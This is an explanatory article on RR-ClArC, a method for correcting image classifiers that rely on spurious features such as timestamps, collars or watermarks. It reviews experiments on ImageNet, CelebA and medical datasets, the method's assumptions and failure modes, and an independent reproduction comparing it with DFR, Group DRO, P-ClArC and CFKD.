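| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 13.4% | 7.1% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 18.6% | 13.2% | 20.5% | 18.9% | 13.2% |
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 13.6% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 19.2% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% |
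| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 26.1% | 14.3% | 25.9% | 21.8% | 21.3% |

RRR has the lowest share, or ties for it, in all six rows, as expected of a method that penalizes gradients at those pixels, but its biased accuracy is never higher than RR-ClArC's. In the last row, RR-ClArC reduced the network's sensitivity along h to 0.00, yet the collar still accounts for 21.3% of the relevance, compared with 26.1% in the vanilla model. Perhaps the network still uses parts of the collar that h does not capture.

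### A second set of medical tests

Pahde and colleagues later ran RR-ClArC on more medical data, again with inserted features. They put a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, on 20% of the melanomas in ISIC. They also put timestamps on 10% of the diseased images in HyperKvasir, a collection of endoscopy pictures, and brightened 10% of the chest X-rays in CheXpert that showed an enlarged heart. Biased accuracies on the three datasets, in that order, were as follows, in percent:

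| Network | Vanilla | RRR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 25 / 67 / 53 | 73 / 96 / – | 58 / 88 / 78 | 64 / 95 / 82 |
| ResNet-50 | 28 / 62 / 44 | 51 / 82 / – | 59 / 92 / 76 | 76 / 96 / 79 |
| Vision transformer | 27 / 42 / 25 | 59 / 54 / – | 30 / 43 / 32 | 31 / 42 / 31 |

With ResNet-50, RR-ClArC did best on all three datasets, and its clean accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the vanilla model's. With VGG-16, RRR did better than RR-ClArC on the black circles, even when Pahde and colleagues generated RRR's masks automatically. They did not try RRR on the brightened X-rays because they considered that feature impossible to localize.

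RR-ClArC fails most clearly on the vision transformer, a newer type of network that the original paper did not test. It reduced the network's average sensitivity along h to 0.00 on all three datasets, but biased accuracy rose by only 4, 0 and 6 points. The inserted features evidently still affected the output through other directions. RRR, which does not use h, raised accuracy by 32 points on ISIC and 12 on HyperKvasir.

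Pahde and colleagues also added static noise to one channel in half of the electrocardiograms labeled with an enlarged left ventricle. When they added the noise to all the test recordings, the vanilla model had a false positive rate of 43% for this condition. RR-ClArC lowered the rate to 9%, and P-ClArC to 2%.

### Correcting a single class

To test whether RR-ClArC can correct the "tench" class without harming others, Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to images from all ImageNet classes and picked the 20 classes whose scores rose most. For VGG-16, most of these involve text or displays, such as "web site", "scoreboard" and "digital clock", but the 20 also include "nematode" and "bathing cap". They compared each corrected model's accuracy on clean images of these classes with the vanilla model's.

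A-ClArC and P-ClArC significantly lowered VGG-16's accuracy on the selected classes. RR-ClArC preserved it when applied to "tench" alone. When Dreyer and colleagues applied RR-ClArC to all the classes, accuracy on the selected classes fell about as much as it did with A-ClArC and P-ClArC. The method and the direction h were the same in both RR-ClArC runs, so this is good evidence that the choice of classes explains the difference.

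RRR also preserved accuracy on these classes when applied to "tench" alone, so this advantage holds only over the earlier ClArC methods. With ResNet-18, P-ClArC even improved accuracy on the selected classes, because the projection also raises low activations along h, and the extra "timestamp" signal can help a network recognize a web site.

### Training time

RR-ClArC increased VGG-16's training time by about 20% on average, compared with 73% for RRR. RR-ClArC's extra backward pass stops at the layer that supplies the CAV, while RRR's continues to the pixels. The 20% average comes mostly from CelebA, where RR-ClArC added 67%, compared with 2% to 10% on the other three datasets. An epoch on ISIC took 110 seconds with ordinary training, 113 with RR-ClArC and 219 with RRR. With EfficientNet-B0, RRR took 4 to 13 times as long as ordinary training, and RR-ClArC took at most 1.5 times as long.

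These times are for a single run, but finding a good penalty weight λ takes trial and error. Biased accuracy rises with λ up to a point, then falls as the penalty starts to damage the rest of the classifier. The best value on Bone Age was 10⁸ for VGG-16 and 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0, so a good setting for one network may not work for another. Dreyer and colleagues tried 22 values from 50 to 10¹². At 10 epochs each, testing them all takes about seven hours for VGG-16 on ISIC with the graphics card they used.

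## What the method assumes and where it fails

RR-ClArC makes a model insensitive to one direction in one layer, at the activations the training images produce. This removes the bias only if someone has found the spurious feature, the direction matches that feature and little else, and the insensitivity also holds at other activations. The user must also find a good penalty weight λ.

Much of the independent evidence on these conditions comes from the reproduction that Delzer and Bender, of the Technical University of Berlin, published in April 2026. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on five datasets, each with two classes and one spurious feature:

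| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain a tumor? | Color cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is an ovarian follicle at an early or a later stage? | Size of the follicle |

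Every dataset except Follicles was altered to make two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in one class and 2% in the other have the spurious feature. In the asymmetric version, the figures are 50% and 2%. Follicles was used unaltered, which brings the total to nine versions.

### Finding and labeling the feature

RR-ClArC requires labels for which images contain the spurious feature. In large datasets, researchers often find these images with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in their 2019 work on Clever Hans predictors. An analyst computes a heatmap for each image, showing how much each pixel or inner activation contributed to the prediction. SpRAy links similar heatmaps in a graph and uses the graph's structure to map each image to a point in a low-dimensional space. Images that the model classifies for similar reasons should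 end up close together. The analyst then inspects the clusters and decides which reflect a spurious feature.

SpRAy worked consistently only on Squares. Delzer and Bender got usable labels for five of the nine versions, and some of those were poor. In symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy's clusters labeled 30 of the people who were not smiling as having the opaque watermark, and only 20% of those labels were right. On Camelyon17, some clusters were based on a black bar covering part of a few images, and on CelebA Blond they were based on background color. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender outlined the clusters by hand. They already knew what to look for and doubt that someone who didn't would have found the same clusters.

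These were hard conditions, since most of the rare groups had only ten images. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues had more success with larger medical datasets. They explain that clustering pixel heatmaps works only for features that appear in roughly the same place in every image. When they clustered the contributions of inner activations instead, they found a group of skin photographs with rulers, which had been scattered when they clustered pixel heatmaps. But Delzer and Bender also used inner activations, so using them would not have been enough to solve their problem.

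Pahde and colleagues also reduce the work of labeling. They compute a CAV from a few known examples, rank the other images by their activation along it, and have a person check the top-ranked images. They then recompute the CAV with the corrected labels and repeat. The rankings turned up rulers in skin photographs and pacemakers in chest X-rays that the existing labels had missed. Both features occur naturally in the data.

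Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), search for spurious directions without labels for the feature. For each class, they break the activations into a few concept vectors and examine the model's mistakes. Suppose the model misses a waterbird photographed on land. The bird's body is already in the picture, so the model probably lacks a watery background. They use the gradient to compute how the activations should change to correct the prediction. If the change tends to add a concept to missed waterbirds and remove it from landbirds that the model mistook for waterbirds, they flag the concept as spurious.

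Suppressing the flagged concepts without retraining raised accuracy in the worst group by up to 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. On CelebA, the concepts only partly matched gender, the benchmark's designated spurious feature. Each concept is a vector in latent space, so RR-ClArC could in principle use it as h. But finding these concepts requires correctly labeled images that the model misclassifies, and a small dataset may have few of them.

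### Estimating the direction and choosing the layer

Even with correct labels, the CAV can be inaccurate. Bareeva and colleagues computed signal-CAVs for ResNet-18 from ordinary images in the dataset and from pairs of images that differed only in the artifact. They then measured the cosine similarity between each CAV and the change in activations when they added the artifact to an image. The similarity was 0.56 with ordinary images and 0.82 with pairs for a green box in computer-generated pictures of birds, and 0.47 and 0.62 for light reflections in skin photographs.

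Bareeva and colleagues calculated these figures by averaging the cosines of individual images. Dreyer and colleagues reported cosines above 0.9 for the average change over all images, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Averaging the cosines of individual images gave lower values in Dreyer and colleagues' tests too.

In Bareeva and colleagues' study, ordinary images sometimes gave a much worse CAV than matched pairs, and the results depended heavily on the network. In VGG-16, the reflection CAV from ordinary images had a cosine of 0.89 with the measured change. In EfficientNet-B0, the cosines for band-aids and skin markers were −0.08 and −0.01, so those CAVs were almost perpendicular to the change. A penalty along such a direction would hardly affect the model's use of the feature. The measurement is imperfect because Bareeva and colleagues had to cut the artifacts out of some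 photographs and paste them onto others.

Some features may not fit a single direction. Delzer and Bender point out that gender in a portrait involves many simpler features, such as beards, makeup and the shape of the chin. On CelebA Blond, RR-ClArC improved average accuracy over the four groups by only about two points.

Dreyer and colleagues took their CAVs from the last convolutional layer, but they call the choice of layer an open question. Delzer and Bender tried 13 positions for the CAV with P-ClArC. On Squares, the best position was right after the first convolutional layer, which fits their expectation that networks represent simple features early. They expected deep layers to work best for gender, but the best positions were the fourth for symmetric CelebA Blond and the sixth for the asymmetric version. The deepest positions were among the worst. Pahde and colleagues also found that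 the best layer for detecting a feature depends on the feature, and may differ from the best layer for locating it in the image.

There is no reliable rule for choosing the layer at which RR-ClArC penalizes the gradient. Moving to an earlier layer also makes the model head longer and less linear, so a small gradient is a weaker guarantee that the output doesn't depend on the spurious feature.

### Useful features along the same direction

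Even a correctly identified spurious direction can carry useful information. In the earlier two-activation example, the head computes 2a₁ + a₂ and the spurious feature raises a₁. Suppose a useful feature raises both activations by 1, and so raises the score by 3. Once the penalty removes the weight on a₁, the useful feature raises the score by only 1, but fine-tuning can restore its full effect by increasing the weight on a₂ to 3. If the useful feature affected only a₁, the head could not use it without also responding to the spurious feature.

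Bareeva and colleagues found this kind of overlap in practice. Skin photographs without reflections varied considerably along the reflection direction, and those with pale skin or white patches scored high on it. The white patches may matter for the diagnosis. In the bird pictures, the green-box direction overlapped with ordinary features of the class the box had become associated with.

The remedy, Reactive ClArC, first runs the model as usual, then applies P-ClArC's projection and recomputes the output only if a condition is met. The condition can be that the model predicts a class associated with the artifact, that a separate classifier detects the artifact in the activations, or both.

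Bareeva and colleagues tested Reactive ClArC on ISIC 2019 with three natural artifacts (band-aids, skin markers and reflections). P-ClArC lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 83.3% to 61.0%, while Reactive ClArC kept it between 83.0% and 83.3%. Pasting reflections onto all the test images reduced the uncorrected model's accuracy to 50.1%. Reactive ClArC raised this to 59.5% when its condition was the predicted class. When the condition also required a detected artifact, accuracy rose only to 50.3%, so a strict condition that protects clean images can leave biased ones uncorrected.

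The paper does not compare Reactive ClArC with RR-ClArC. RR-ClArC can exempt particular classes from correction, but its fine-tuned weights apply to every image, whether or not the artifact is present. Reactive ClArC doesn't change the weights, so the model can't learn to rely more on other features.

### When a zero gradient is not enough

A zero gradient along h guarantees only that a very small step in that direction leaves the output almost unchanged. Adding a real timestamp or collar to an image is a much larger step, so it can still change the output.

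For a linear head with weights w, moving a distance t along h changes the output by t(w · h), so if w · h is zero, the output stays the same for every t. In a head with ReLU units, the output can change even if the gradient along h is zero at the starting point. For example, if a head with one activation computes max(0, a − 1), its gradient at a = 0.5 is zero, but adding 1 to the activation raises the output from 0 to 0.5.

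Training images that contain the feature can expose this problem, because at a = 1.5 the gradient is 1 and the penalty is positive. But the penalty can miss a bias even when the training data include both kinds of image. Consider a head that computes

max(0, a − 1) − max(0, a − 2)

The output is 0 below a = 1, rises to 1 at a = 2, and stays there. If clean images have a = 0.5 and biased images have a = 2.5, the gradient and the penalty are zero for all of them, even though the feature still changes the output from 0 to 1.

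This matters less for ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 when the CAV comes from the last convolutional layer, since little more than a linear classifier follows. More ReLU layers follow the CAV's layer in VGG-16, and in any network whose CAV comes from an earlier layer. Accuracy on biased images is a better test than the remaining gradient because it measures the effect of the whole feature.

### Tuning the penalty and choosing a model

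On Bone Age, the best λ was 5,000 times larger for EfficientNet-B0 than for VGG-16. Part of this difference may come from the scale of h. The penalty is squared, so doubling the length of h quadruples it, and λ must be four times smaller to have the same effect. Searching for λ requires validation images on which relying on the spurious feature leads to the wrong answer. There may be very few of these when the feature occurs naturally, although experimenters who insert the feature themselves can make as many as they like.

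Delzer and Bender designed their experiments around this shortage. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, except Follicles, which has 1,507 images. Each minority group, the 2% of a class that breaks the pattern, has only 8 training images and 2 validation images.

They divided the images into four groups, by class and by whether the feature is present. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, and worst group accuracy is the lowest of the four. They used the average on the validation images to choose RR-ClArC's settings. With two images in a group, a single image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5, so a poor model can easily get the highest average by luck.

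They compared RR-ClArC with four other methods. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO trains the whole network with extra weight on the groups that have the highest loss. P-ClArC here included some fine-tuning after the projection. The fourth, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), adds artificial images to the training data. The average group accuracies on the test images were as follows, in percent. All columns but the last use the true labels for the spurious feature where a method needs them:

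| Dataset version | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | CFKD | RR-ClArC | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 86.6 | 80.5 | – |
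| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 79.1 | 74.5 | – |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 87.2 | 78.6 | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 81.3 | – |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

With true labels, RR-ClArC improved the average in eight of the nine cases and came second overall, with a mean gain of 14.3 points compared with 19.4 for CFKD and 10.6 for P-ClArC. The average fell only on asymmetric Camelyon17, where accuracy in the worst group still rose from 42.1% to 54.9%.

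Follicles is the closest of these tests to ordinary medical use, because Delzer and Bender neither inserted the spurious feature nor strengthened its correlation with the label. RR-ClArC raised the average there from 72.5% to 79.8%, though DFR and CFKD did better. The test set has only about 150 images, so small differences between methods mean little.

With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC made the Follicles model worse than it was before correction. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, its gain shrank from 17.4 points to 5.7. Delzer and Bender found that one of the 20 candidate models with the highest validation scores in that experiment would have done about as well on the test images as the model they chose with true labels. So the noisy labels still allowed a good correction, but the mislabeled validation images led to the choice of a worse model. On Follicles with SpRAy's labels, the validation scores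 were so uninformative that Delzer and Bender compare the selection to picking a model at random.

RR-ClArC was also very sensitive to its settings. Small adjustments could change the accuracy drastically, and settings that worked for one version of a dataset could fail on the other. On symmetric Squares, the runs with SpRAy's labels and with the true labels differed by 7 points, even though the labels were almost identical. Delzer and Bender conclude that this raises doubts about whether results obtained with the method can be reproduced. Fine-tuning sometimes took more than 200 epochs, compared with the fixed 10 in the original paper and at most 25 for P-ClArC, so a thorough search for good settings requires a lot of compute.

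Their search may have put RR-ClArC at a disadvantage, because it covered values of λ between 0.1 and 10⁷, all below the best values that Dreyer and colleagues reported for Bone Age and CelebA. The two ranges may not be directly comparable, since the best λ depends on the scale of h and of the activations. A wider search might still have given better results, but it would have meant choosing among even more candidates with two validation images per minority group.

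CFKD, which ranked first, uses a generative model to alter each image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. For example, if the prediction changes to "smiling" but only the watermark is different, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, "not smiling". This adds examples to the minority groups without requiring labels for the spurious feature.

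In practice, CFKD's teacher would be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used a second classifier that they had trained on a balanced version of the data. This gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. Bender also co-developed CFKD, and Delzer has since co-written a paper on it. However, they mostly ran CFKD with its default settings, while they tuned RR-ClArC extensively. The conflict of interest matters less for RR-ClArC's lead over P-ClArC, Group DRO and DFR. But DFR was at a disadvantage because it normally retrains on images that the model has not seen, and here it had to reuse the training images, most of which the model already classified perfectly.
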